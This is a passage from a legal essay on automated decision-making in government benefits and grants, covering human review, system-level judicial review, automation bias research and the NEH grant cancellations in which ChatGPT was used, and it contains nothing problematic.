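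Such a breach might not undo the refusal of Ms Hale's claim. Article 22C generally allows a department to refuse claims by machine and to provide most of the safeguards afterwards. If the department ignored her request for human intervention, the natural remedy would be an order to provide it. She would have a stronger argument under the EU's Article 22, which prohibits the automated decision itself unless an exception applies. Under either article, a court might expect her to use the remedies in data protection law first.

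If a human was meaningfully involved in a decision, Article 22C gives the person affected no rights to enforce. Huq points out that this is true even when AI materially influences the outcome, which is why he looks to the *Tameside* duty to inquire.

### A reviewer added for appearances

An organisation can avoid the safeguards by putting a person into the process. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* gives employers two options. They can accept that a process is automated and provide the safeguards, or redesign it so that human involvement is meaningful. The second option is good for applicants if the reviewer really considers their cases. But a reviewer who approves every automated decision costs much less, and the two kinds of review may look alike on paper.

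This rule creates the opposite incentive to the one that Ng and colleagues feared in Australia, where an agency might automate fully to avoid judicial review. To avoid both judicial review and the data protection safeguards, an agency would have to tell the regulator that the officer was meaningfully involved in refusing Ms Hale's claim, and tell a court that no officer had reached a conclusion about it. If the first statement is true, the second is almost certainly false, because meaningful involvement requires more than the mental process test does.

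The usual reply to the concern about nominal reviewers is that regulators and courts look at how decisions are made in practice. In its draft, the ICO rejects involvement that is "just a token gesture" and tells organisations to record how the human was involved. In SCHUFA, the CJEU looked at how lenders used the score rather than at who formally refused the loan. A department would therefore probably lose if someone proved that its officer had approved 200 refusals in ten minutes.

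This rule is difficult to rely on because someone has to prove that the human involvement was not meaningful. Ms Hale receives a letter from an officer, and the department does not tell her about the program because it believes, or says it believes, that the officer's involvement was meaningful. She therefore has little reason to suspect that she is entitled to be told. Uber's drivers at least had one another and a human rights association to coordinate their complaint. Even well-meaning organisations may misjudge the standard, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement it inconsistently.

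Mariano delli Santi (2025), in *Briefing*, a paper for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, recommended extending the Article 22 rights to partly automated decisions. This would remove most of the reason to add a nominal reviewer. But the extension could also cover almost everything a modern department does, including a decision by an officer who had used a computer only to find a file. A narrower version could apply the rights only when software strongly influenced the outcome, as in SCHUFA, but people would still argue about how strong the influence was. Starting with the duty to inform might be more practical. If departments disclosed in every refusal letter when a program had recommended the refusal, recipients could decide whether to ask what the officer had done.

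### The five levels in reverse

At level 1, where the officer does the arithmetic herself, Ms Hale has no right to human intervention under Article 22C, even though she has suffered the same mistake as at level 5. This is defensible if the right's purpose is to supply a human where one was missing, but it means she must rely on ordinary appeals to correct an error made by a person.

At Level 2, the officer also worked out for herself whether Ms Hale met the conditions, but the income figure in the machine summary effectively decided the claim. Under SCHUFA, Ms Hale could argue that producing the figure was itself an automated decision, since the officer relied on it without checking. The department would answer that the officer had the whole file and could have checked the figure. That answer would be more convincing if officers regularly corrected the summaries.

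At level 3 the officer meets the ICO's criteria if she understands the program well enough to question it. Ms Hale then loses the special rights, although judicial review is straightforward.

The officer at level 4 has authority to reject the recommendations and may be well trained, but she has not looked at the facts of Ms Hale's case. Her involvement is therefore not meaningful by the ICO's criteria. Ms Hale should get the safeguards and may also have a reviewable decision. This is her best legal position at any level where an officer takes part, if she can find out what happened. In the example of 60 approvals in an hour, the officer may have been meaningfully involved in the four difficult cases but not in the other 56.

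These rights were designed for Level 5, and the ICO gives an automated assessment of benefit entitlement based on profiling as an example. Under a possible exception in the ICO's draft, software does not make a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A department could argue that an income limit is such a rule. The better view is that the program did more than apply the limit, because it first had to classify the $9,100 deposit, and did so wrongly. The CJEU's broad understanding of a "decision" also supports Ms Hale. If the department's argument succeeded, she would have no right to human intervention under Article 22C even though no human had ever seen her claim.

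## The view that courts should review the system

The data protection safeguards, like the mental process test, depend on what a person did in the individual case. At level 5 nobody did anything about Ms Hale's claim, but people had already made the choices that led to her refusal. They had decided how the program would recognise wages, approved its purchase, and decided that an unexplained $9,100 deposit did not need an officer's attention. Some lawyers and judges argue that automation moves human judgement from the individual case to these earlier choices, and that courts should review those choices.

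The argument also applies to choices made outside the code. At level 4, the department also chose how many claims to put in the officer's queue, whether she could approve them all at once, and how long she had. With machine learning, nobody writes the rule the program applies, but people still choose the data it learns from, what it predicts, and how many mistakes they will accept.

### What a court would examine

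In *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024), Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, suggested that courts could hold an authority responsible for whatever its system does. By adopting the system, the authority settles an indefinite number of later cases in advance, so "the will of the computer is the will of the authority". Ms Hale could then sue the authority even without a deeming provision, though Sales thought courts would still have to work out whether the output is a "decision".

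He thinks courts should ask what officials knew about the system. Officials should have considered whether its inputs have a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, how accurate it is in live use, how much weight to give factors it leaves out, and how uncertain the causal link is between its inputs and its predictions. The question about live use would help Ms Hale most, because a department might have tested its program on tidy sample claims and never checked how it handled real bank statements.

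Sales also made the more radical proposal that, if an authority cannot explain how its system works, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and require an official to make it again. He did not repeat this proposal in *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers that covers much of the same ground. Neither lecture is binding law, and the presumption would be a large step for a court to take without legislation.

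Jennifer Cobbe had already listed questions for English courts in *Administrative Law and the Machines of Government* (2019), which combines administrative law, data protection law and a technical account of machine learning. Sales draws on her work for two points. A program may be unsuitable for decisions that need case-by-case discretion or frequent exceptions, which concerns the choice to automate at all. A court may also suspect bias if a program's decisions consistently favour or disadvantage a particular group, a pattern that nobody could see in Ms Hale's file alone.

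In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh argued that explaining a model's output is not enough, because much of what matters legally happens before and after the model runs. They divided the process into commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions with it and investigating it afterwards. They said agencies should keep suitable records at each stage, so a reviewer can examine a single decision and the whole process. For the carer payment program, those records might include the definition of income in the contract, the test results, the figures on the officer's screen and the department's response to complaints.

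This proposal is mainly for the people who build and run systems, but courts would depend on it. British public bodies have a duty of candour, which requires them to explain the relevant facts to the court. The duty is of little use if nobody keeps the records, or if the agency deletes them daily, as the Canadian immigration department did with the material that Chinook generated.

### Rules and systems as the target

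English courts have already gone some way towards reviewing systems. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025), Sales discussed *Johnson*, the case about monthly wages and universal credit, as an example of officials oversimplifying a problem so that a computer could handle it. The government had defended its rule partly by arguing that the system needed simple inputs to calculate payments for millions of people. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument.

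His other example was *Bridges*, the challenge to live facial recognition by South Wales Police. Besides the fault in the impact assessment, the Court of Appeal found that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where to use the cameras. It also held that the force had breached its equality duty by failing to satisfy itself that the software had no unacceptable racial bias. Because the fault was in how the force had adopted the software, Mr Bridges did not have to prove that it was biased, which made his case much easier to prove.

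Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, went further in two rulings in 2019. Teachers complained that an algorithm had assigned them to schools far from home, or to posts they had not chosen, while colleagues with lower rankings did better. In April the court held that the rule behind an algorithm is still a general administrative rule, which people make and a machine only applies. The court concluded that a judge must therefore be able to examine the rule fully, including who wrote it, how they developed it, what priorities they gave it and which data they selected.

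The Council of State confirmed this in December and rejected commercial secrecy as an excuse. It reasoned that companies supplying software for the exercise of public power accept the transparency that comes with that power. A lower court in Rome had objected to letting an algorithm replace officials at all. The Council of State accepted automation in principle but required the ministry to be able to explain it. Its position is the clearest judicial support for reviewing the system, although the claimants were teachers contesting their own assignments rather than software in general.

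### The South African grant

In South Africa, two organisations challenged the rules of an entire benefit program, the Social Relief of Distress grant. The grant began in May 2020 and pays R370 a month to people with almost no income. From April 2022, applicants could apply only online. The social security agency compared their details with government databases and asked their banks how much money they had received that month. If deposits exceeded the income limit, which later rose to R624, the agency refused the claim. Applicants could appeal but could not submit new evidence.

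Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall in recipients to the digital process. The digital process is only part of the explanation, because the April regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350. The article's author, Mark Gaffley, works for the Global Center on AI Governance. The appeal court has admitted the Center as a friend of the court, according to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026).

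The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants sued on their own behalf and in the public interest, with affidavits from 79 grant applicants. They challenged the regulations and the way the agency checked people's means, but did not ask the High Court to set aside any particular refusal.

They won on most points in January 2025. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Twala held that "income" means money someone receives regularly from work or investments. The bank check counted every deposit, including money an applicant was holding for somebody else. He found the check, "which is fully automated", unfair and unreasonable. He found the same of the databases, which both sides accepted were unreliable. He inferred that the government was using these methods to exclude eligible people and save money.

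This is very close to Ms Hale's complaint about her insurance payout, but it concerned millions of people. Twala did not need to find an official who had considered anybody's claim, or ask whether a computer's refusal was a decision. He also did not need to read any code, because the agency had described the bank check as a blunt instrument in its own reports, and the government had not contradicted the applicants' accounts of how the databases excluded them.

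The court ordered the government to accept applications in person, increase the grant progressively and raise the income limit with the cost of living, as Damons reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026). The ruling also requires the agency to let people submit new evidence on appeal, according to Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025).

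The ruling may be overturned on appeal. Twala gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025 (Damons, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*, 2025). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. Damons reported on 25 November that the government was still waiting for the decision.

At the hearing, the two organisations relied on a 33% error rate in the databases and a 99% rejection rate for appeals, according to Roberts in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). These figures are part of their argument, not findings of the court. The rejection rate is hard to interpret, because people who could not submit new evidence had little chance of succeeding even if the first decision was wrong.

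### How robodebt averaged income, and how it ended

Under Australia's robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the government looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. Each fortnight's payment depended on the person's earnings in that fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only annual earnings. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the person did not provide payslips or other evidence to explain the difference, the department could use the average to calculate a debt.

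Suppose a student earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Averaging her income over the year gives $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits. The arithmetic is correct, but the method works only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits do not have.

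Individual reviews did not stop this. From 2017, members of the federal merits tribunal ruled in some cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal and kept using the method for everyone else. In 2019 a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The department recalculated it as zero, which left her without a live dispute.

Deanna Amato's case succeeded later that year. The government had taken her tax refund to pay an alleged debt. It returned the money after she sued, but the case continued because she also claimed interest. In November 2019 the government conceded, and the court declared by consent that the demand was invalid. The averaged figures could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the debt. A few days earlier, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

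The government later refunded $740 million to more than 381,000 people, according to Sales. A class action settlement that the Federal Court approved in 2021 added $112 million. The class action was a claim for money, not a judicial review.

Robodebt is good evidence that correcting individual cases can leave an unlawful system in place, but weaker evidence that people need a special kind of claim to challenge the system. Amato challenged her own debt on an ordinary ground, and her case mattered to everyone else because the same reasoning applied to them. The government also conceded, so no judge had to decide whether courts could review the system itself.

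### Who can sue, over what, and when

By reviewing the system, courts can address faults that no single file reveals, such as a program that wrongly refuses one group more often than another. They also don't have to identify an officer who deliberated over the decision. But several procedural rules are written for claims about a particular act that affected the claimant.

Standing is easiest to establish in South Africa, whose constitution lets people enforce its bill of rights in the public interest. English courts require a sufficient interest and often accept that a campaign group has one. The ADJR Act requires a "person who is aggrieved", and a general concern about how government uses software would not usually be enough. An organisation can still support someone whom the system has harmed, but the agency can end the case by correcting that person's claim, as it did with Masterton and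 as New Zealand's courts allowed in *Yorston*.

The choice to buy or configure a program may also not be reviewable. Under *Tang*, Ms Hale would have to show that the choice affected legal rights or obligations, but it changes nobody's rights until the program decides a claim. There is a similar obstacle in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990) that an environmental group could not use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge a whole government program and had to identify a particular final action.

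The South African organisations could challenge regulations, which have legal force of their own. Where the rule exists only in the software, the best reply is that a person can challenge the rule by challenging a refusal, as *Bond* allows. Ms Hale could argue that the refusal she received is unlawful because the program's rule is unlawful.

Time limits are a problem because a pattern may take years to appear. In England a claimant must normally bring a claim promptly, and within three months of the grounds first arising. Sales thought this could make access to justice almost impossible when a system is opaque. He wanted courts to extend the limit more readily and to apply the duty of candour before a claim begins, so that people can find out how the system works in time to challenge it. The limit matters less while the system is still running, because a fresh refusal starts a new period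 for the person who receives it.

### Technical evidence and policy

Sales expects these cases to be expensive. A claimant may need the code, which the court might release only to a small group under a duty of confidentiality. Both sides may need experts, and the judge may have to hear them cross-examined, which is rare in judicial review. Sales suggests that design documents and training manuals will become important evidence.

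The South African and robodebt cases suggest that this objection applies mainly to complex systems. Anyone who knew that the bank check counted every deposit, or that robodebt divided by 26, could see the mistake. A model that had learned patterns from millions of past claims would be much harder to examine. For such cases, Sales proposes that once there are signs of a systemic problem, the authority should have to explain the system's operation and results, because it has the information. This would modestly extend what courts already do when a party fails to produce evidence that only it could produce. Twala took a similar approach. When the government complained that the organisations had avoided a procedure under which it would have produced a record and reasons, he answered that it had had ample opportunity to explain itself in its affidavits.

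The more serious objection is that judges may end up running government programs. South Africa's Treasury said expanding the grant as the High Court ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to Damons in *South Africa* (2026). Twala acknowledged that judges are not experts in budgeting and said it was not for him to tell the government what to do about the amount. But he went well beyond faults in the software by also holding that allowing the grant to lose value breached the constitution.

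English law sets a stricter limit. Sales warned against reviewing a system simply because it creates an unacceptable risk of unfairness, citing *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021), a Supreme Court judgment he co-wrote. A court should ask whether officials can operate the policy lawfully, or whether its requirements mean that a "material and identifiable number of cases" will be handled unlawfully. Otherwise judges would have to decide how many errors are too many, using statistics they are poorly equipped to assess.

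This distinction matters for software. A rule that counts every deposit as wages will always be wrong about insurance payouts, so a court can identify the affected cases in advance. A program that misreads 3% of bank statements at random may harm just as many people, but it contains no rule that requires an unlawful result. In England, the better argument against such a program would be that the authority did not do enough to find out about the errors, as in *Bridges*.

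South Africa currently offers organisations the easiest route to review, though the appeal could change that. Italy gives an affected person the strongest claim to see how the algorithm works. England has fairly broad rules on who can sue and what they can challenge, but the time limit is short and courts are cautious about reviewing policy. Australia and the United States make it hardest to challenge a system directly, so claimants there usually need a refusal, a debt or another final act to challenge.

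### What a system challenge could win for Ms Hale

Suppose the program refuses 3,000 carers in a year because it mistakes one-off payments for wages, and only 20 of them go to court. At level 5, a successful challenge to the rule could stop the department from using it and lead to new decisions for all 3,000, including those who never suspected a mistake. If Ms Hale challenged only her own refusal, the department could pay her and leave the program unchanged.

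At level 4, a system challenge could target the queue. If the department's targets left an officer three seconds per claim, a court could find that the process made it impossible to consider the evidence of care as the Act requires. It would not have to decide whether the click that refused Ms Hale's claim was a decision, or what the officer was thinking. The argument would be weaker if officers could take longer but chose not to, because the department could then say that its process was lawful and that a particular officer had not followed it.

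An individual challenge can correct errors that a system challenge would miss. If the department lost a doctor's letter from Ms Hale's file, the refusal might be unlawful even though the program worked perfectly. A court could also set aside her refusal without deciding what should happen to anyone else. Sales thinks that in a case about thousands of past decisions, courts may have to give the authority time to repair a useful system instead of making it scrap the system at once. Ms Hale could be waiting for her money all that time.

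Even if a challenge to the income rule succeeded completely, it would not settle whether she provides constant care. To contest a finding against her on that point, she would need a court or tribunal to examine her own case.

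## What officials do with machine output and how a court finds out

If Ms Hale contests the finding about her father's care, a court may have to decide whether the officer considered the evidence or just accepted the program's recommendation. Research on officials who use such programs has found that some combine the program's advice with what they already know, while others hardly ever depart from it. So Ms Hale needs evidence of how the officer handled her own claim, and the department holds most of it.

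### Experiments and field trials

The best recent evidence that officials can use their own judgement comes from child protection in the United States. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in one county with a sample of 4,681. About 170 social workers, in teams of about five, decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal to foster care. The workers were free to ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

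Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the control group, although the teams investigated about the same share of families. The teams did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the tool drew their attention to things the score left out, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. The improvement was greatest in complicated cases, including those where workers had said they were unsure.

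So officials do sometimes use a machine's advice carefully, as at level 3, and these teams did so with only minutes for each family. But the conditions were favourable. The workers discussed each case as a group, had information the program lacked and knew what went into the score, and the score came without a recommended decision. The officer at level 4, by contrast, works alone through 200 claims, each with "refuse" already on the screen.

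Grimon and Mills also estimated that the workers did better with the tool than the tool would have done alone. They simulated this comparison because they could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide. They also describe a similar trial at another agency, in which Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) found that teams with a tool spent slightly less time on discussion. The pandemic disrupted that trial, which could not show whether children were better or worse off.

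A military experiment also found fairly sensible use of advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy with similar members of the public from several countries. Each participant identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets were less prone than the public to trust the algorithm too much or too little. But cadets taking a survey are in a very different situation from benefits officers with a backlog, and the comparison does not establish whether training or selection explains the difference between cadets and the public. The design is still useful because it records people's judgments before they saw the advice.

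In earlier Dutch experiments, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked 2,854 people across three studies to imagine they were on a school board deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. As Kazim and Tomlinson explain, participants saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a numerical prediction of future performance. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a person. None of the studies found that participants were more likely to follow the prediction when told it came from an algorithm. The civil servants in the third study were less likely to follow it, perhaps because a scandal over an algorithm in the childcare benefits system had just been in the news.

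In the second study, however, participants relied more on a low prediction when the teacher had a Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, where people follow advice when it fits a stereotype. They did not find it among the civil servants in the third study. Research on bail decisions in Kentucky suggests that overrides can be selective too. According to Kazim and Tomlinson, Albright found that judges were more likely to override an algorithm to impose harsher conditions on black defendants than on similar white defendants. So an official who often disagrees with a program is not necessarily considering cases properly.

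Kazim and Tomlinson cite a 2012 review of 74 papers that found automation bias in many fields. People are more likely to over-rely on a system when their workload is heavy or its output is complicated to check, although too little work can have the same effect. They may check more closely if missing a problem would be serious. In one study, people lost trust in a system after seeing it make errors, but trusted it again once they knew why it might err, even when the system was unreliable. The British proposal to train reviewers in a system's limitations could therefore backfire, because an officer who learns that the program sometimes misreads bank deposits could trust it more.

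Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are generally unable to do what such policies expect of them. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before relying on it. The child protection trial is a counterexample to his conclusion, but it is also the kind of evidence he wanted. A department that cited the trial to defend bulk approvals would be using evidence about a very different process.

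### Why a low override rate proves little

Critics often point to how rarely officials override a program. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate a woman's risk of further violence from a partner or former partner. Eticas, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the system's risk level in 95% of cases.

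These figures are consistent with rubber-stamping, but also with careful officials using a good program. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, 30 of them wrong, and two officials each override 26, a rate of 2.6%. The careful official corrects 24 of the mistakes and wrongly changes two correct recommendations. The careless official picks 26 at random and on average catches fewer than one mistake.

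The 0.58% rate would be much more informative alongside the program's error rate. If an audit had found that 10% of the Polish categories were mistaken, the clerks could have corrected at most about 6% of the mistakes, even if every change they made was right. That would be good evidence that their checks were not working, but the 0.58% rate alone is not enough to establish this.

Whether officials override a system also depends on how much trouble doing so causes them. Under Nevada's plan for AI-drafted unemployment rulings, as Pasquale describes it, a referee who disagrees with a draft must revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy, which gives a referee with mild doubts a reason to sign. Officials may also influence the outcome without overriding the system. Spanish police officers complete the questionnaire that VioGén uses, so their judgement can affect the risk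 level it produces.

The override rate may change even if the program does not. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge whose response to an algorithm depends on how often she sees its recommendations, how busy she is and how much she trusts it. The paper does not study real judges, but its model is a good reason to be cautious about pilots. If officers overrode 8% of recommendations during a quiet trial, the department could not assume they would be as attentive when they had a backlog.

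The department could run a better test by mixing some deliberately wrong recommendations into the queue and counting how many the officers catch, provided it corrected any they missed before anyone lost a payment. It could also ask officers to record their own view of some claims before they see the recommendation, as the cadets did. It could compare the time officers spend on simple and difficult files, since officers who take 20 seconds whether a file has two pages or 80 are probably not reading the long ones.

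All these tests measure how officers usually behave. Even the careful officer in the example missed six of the 30 mistakes, and Ms Hale's refusal could be one of the six.

### Who has to prove what happened

A person seeking judicial review normally has to prove the legal fault. Courts also apply the presumption of regularity, assuming that an official did the job properly until there is evidence otherwise. If the refusal letter says the officer considered all the evidence, Ms Hale has to give the court some reason to doubt it.

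In *Pintarich*, the agency wanted to prove an absence of thought, and it could call its own officer to explain what he had been thinking. Ms Hale has no such witness, while the department knows who approved the refusal, what was on the screen and whether anyone opened the file. If the department does not call the officer, an Australian court may more readily draw an inference against it, but only if Ms Hale has already produced enough evidence to call for an answer.

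In Australia, Ms Hale would probably start by asking for a statement of reasons under section 13 of the ADJR Act. If the statement does not mention the doctor's letter, the court might infer that the officer overlooked it. But the officer can write the statement after Ms Hale asks for it, with time to read the file properly and perhaps with a lawyer's help, so it may contain good reasons that the officer did not have when she clicked "approve". Section 13 also applies only to decisions, so at level 5 Ms Hale could be refused the explanation that would help her show what happened.

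The English duty of candour goes further in one respect, because it covers relevant facts that harm the public body's own case. If Ms Hale argued in England that nobody had considered her evidence, the department should disclose that a program recommended the refusal and that the officer approved it in a batch. But the department decides what is relevant, usually in a written statement from a senior official who may not know how junior staff use the software. Ms Hale would therefore do well to ask specific questions at the start, such as whether the officer opened the medical letters.

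In Canadian immigration cases, the department gives the court a tribunal record with the decision, the reasons and the relevant papers in its possession. These documents are harder to alter afterwards than an explanation. However, the record can contain only what the department kept, and in *Mehrara* the court did not require the officer's working notes. A record could therefore be legally complete without showing that the officer used a program. Documents are more useful than candour to a claimant who doubts the official account, but less useful to one who has no idea that software was involved.

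### The American rule against probing officials' minds

American courts have been the most reluctant to let claimants question officials about their thinking. Their rule against such questioning comes from a long dispute about what market agencies could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. In 1936, the Supreme Court held that the Secretary of Agriculture could not fix the rates without considering the evidence, because "the one who decides must hear". A lower court later let the agencies question the Secretary about his decision. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court held that they should not have asked him how he reached his conclusions, how thoroughly he studied the record or how he consulted his subordinates. The Court thought that judges and administrators should respect each other's independence.

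Under the *Morgan* cases, an official must consider the evidence, but a claimant normally cannot ask the official whether he did.

Claimants must rely on the administrative record, which should contain everything the decision-makers directly or indirectly considered. A federal court in Massachusetts explained, in a ruling on FindLaw, that judges assume the agency compiled the record properly unless clear evidence shows otherwise. If a claimant shows that the record may be incomplete, the court can allow limited discovery (compulsory disclosure of evidence) to settle the point. To inquire into an official's real motives, the claimant must go further and make a strong showing of "bad faith or improper behavior", according to Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity's Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action*.

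The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *When Government Gets it Right* (2025) lists signs that can help to overcome the presumption, including a decision made much faster than usual, an unusually short record, and objections from career staff. A court may then order the agency to hand over documents, answer written questions or make officials available to testify. Speed is a useful clue when an agency first starts to approve recommendations in bulk, but once it decides every claim in seconds, no single decision is unusually fast.

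The presumption has weakened recently. By March 2026, Just Security had counted 90 cases since the start of the second Trump administration in which courts expressed distrust of the federal government's account of the facts. Another Just Security article traces part of this change to a 2019 census case in which the Supreme Court did not take the government's stated reasons at face value. These disputes were mostly about officials' motives, so they may not help someone whose only complaint is that an officer rushed a decision.

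### How discovery exposed the use of ChatGPT

One of those disputes did reveal the use of a chatbot. In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities had awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, quoted one version of the cancellation letter. The letter, sent under the name of the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, said that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and that the agency was redirecting its funds. It did not mention artificial intelligence.

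The administrative record did not mention it either. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which explained who had selected the grants or how. In July 2025, with little more evidence than this, McMahon thought the claimants were likely to win on free speech. But they had not shown that they were likely to win on their argument that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's office, had cancelled the grants without legal authority.

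That December, McMahon (2025), in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, found that the record was "far from complete" and that the government had not reviewed its files in good faith. She ordered thorough searches and required the government to make four officials available for questioning, as she recounted in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *The Authors Guild v. NEH* (2026). The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. It tried to withhold another 96 as privileged, but she ordered it to produce those too, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

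The new evidence showed that two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, had run the process. The agency's staff had already rated the grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). For grants the staff had rated as having no connection, Fox gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked whether it related "at all" to DEI. He asked for a yes or no and an explanation of less than 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He then copied the answers word for word into the lists he used to select grants for cancellation.

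Cavanaugh testified that they looked at each grant's description, its size and how much money was left. They did not open the applications. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He objected to some of the cancellations but conceded in an email to Fox that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. McDonald testified that he had not typed his signature on the letters, and that presumably DOGE staff had.

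In May 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations breached the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. She also held that DOGE had no authority to make them, an argument that had looked weak before discovery. The government argued that it had not classified grants by race or other protected characteristics. McMahon answered that the government could not treat ChatGPT's output as an independent actor's work, because officials had adopted the classifications as their own.

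The judge compared ChatGPT's answers in the spreadsheet and noticed that it had linked a project about Chinese American veterans to DEI but not one for veterans and residents in West Texas. The emails showed who was in charge. The spreadsheet did not record whether anyone had opened the applications, so she needed testimony to establish that nobody had.

The case is very good evidence that an official record can leave out the software entirely, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary claimant could find this out. McMahon had obvious grounds for suspicion, because 27 documents could hardly explain 1,400 cancellations, and the claimants included national organisations that could afford months of litigation. Ms Hale's department, by contrast, might hand over a normal-looking file with a claim form, some medical letters and a refusal. The government appealed in July 2026, so the ruling may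 not be final.

McMahon also considered whether to penalise the government for lost evidence. The officials had used Signal, a messaging service, which had automatically deleted some of their messages. She declined to impose a penalty because the claimants had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to deprive them of evidence. Such a loss could harm a claimant with less other evidence. Under the American rule, a court could then take steps to repair the harm, but it could presume that the lost messages were unfavourable to the government only if the claimant proved intent.

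### Reasons that nobody thought of

Fox's list had a separate explanation for each grant that he put to ChatGPT. A reader who did not know where the explanations came from would think someone had considered each grant individually. One project aimed to digitise old medical books with movable flaps, and ChatGPT linked it to DEI because it promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". When the claimants' lawyers showed McDonald this explanation, he agreed that it mischaracterised the grant.

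The ChatGPT explanations were easy to discredit because they were poor. Better ones would have been harder to challenge, even if Fox had also copied them without reading them. Pasquale mentions that staff of two American federal judges used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants. Mistakes like these are strong evidence that nobody checked the draft, but a court can infer little from an error-free draft about whether anyone checked it.

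AI-drafted reasons can record an officer's own thinking. An officer might read Ms Hale's file, note that Ms Hale's father manages alone for most of the day, and ask a program to turn the notes into a letter. The letter would then give the officer's reasons in the program's words. If the program wrote the letter before the officer opened the file, the letter could not record the officer's thinking, even if the wording were identical. The court would therefore need to know whether the notes or the draft came first.

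Changes to the draft can help a court tell whether the officer read it. An officer who deletes a wrong statement about the father's medication has almost certainly read that part. But an unchanged draft is as ambiguous as a low override rate, because the officer may have checked it and found nothing to correct, or may not have checked it at all.

A more direct test would be to ask the officer to explain the decision without the draft in front of her. McDonald faced roughly this test and could not defend several of the explanations on the list that went out under his authority. Courts rarely allow such questioning, and in the United States the *Morgan* rule normally prevents it.

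Agencies could do some of this checking themselves. Pasquale discusses "thoughtfulness audits", which the law professor Adam Samaha views with some scepticism. Samaha points out that rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, that audits cost money, and that the courts that want more thought do not usually manage the staff. He also argues that rubber-stamping is sometimes a reasonable way to make good decisions at an acceptable cost. That may be true of routine approvals, but it does not help an officer whose governing Act requires her to be satisfied about the evidence herself.

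### Records that would show deliberation

The most useful records are those an agency makes while the official is working, before anyone complains. Four kinds would help a court decide whether the officer considered Ms Hale's evidence of care.

| Record | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the case | Whether the officer had long enough to read the medical letters | The file may stay open while she does something else, and an experienced officer may be quick |
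| Material opened | Whether she opened the doctor's letter before refusing | She may open a document without reading it, or read an accurate summary instead |
| Changes made | Whether she corrected the program's figures or its draft | A correct draft needs no changes |
| Reasons for agreeing | Why she thought the evidence fell short | She may paste in a stock phrase or let the program write the reasons |

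The first two are most convincing when they count against the department. An officer who never opened the file cannot have considered a letter that was only in the file. If she had it open for nine minutes, she probably read some of it, but a court cannot tell from the log what she made of it.

Reasons for agreeing are especially valuable because many systems would require reasons only when an official disagrees, which makes agreement easier and leaves no evidence of the thought behind it. The department could require a sentence in both cases and ask the official to mention a particular document. "Agreed, criteria not met" would prove very little, but "The doctor's letter of 3 May says he needs help only with meals" would be hard to write without reading the letter, unless a program wrote it.

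The child protection teams show that this is practical. Even with little time for each family, they typed notes into a shared document as they talked, recording the main facts and what they thought should happen.

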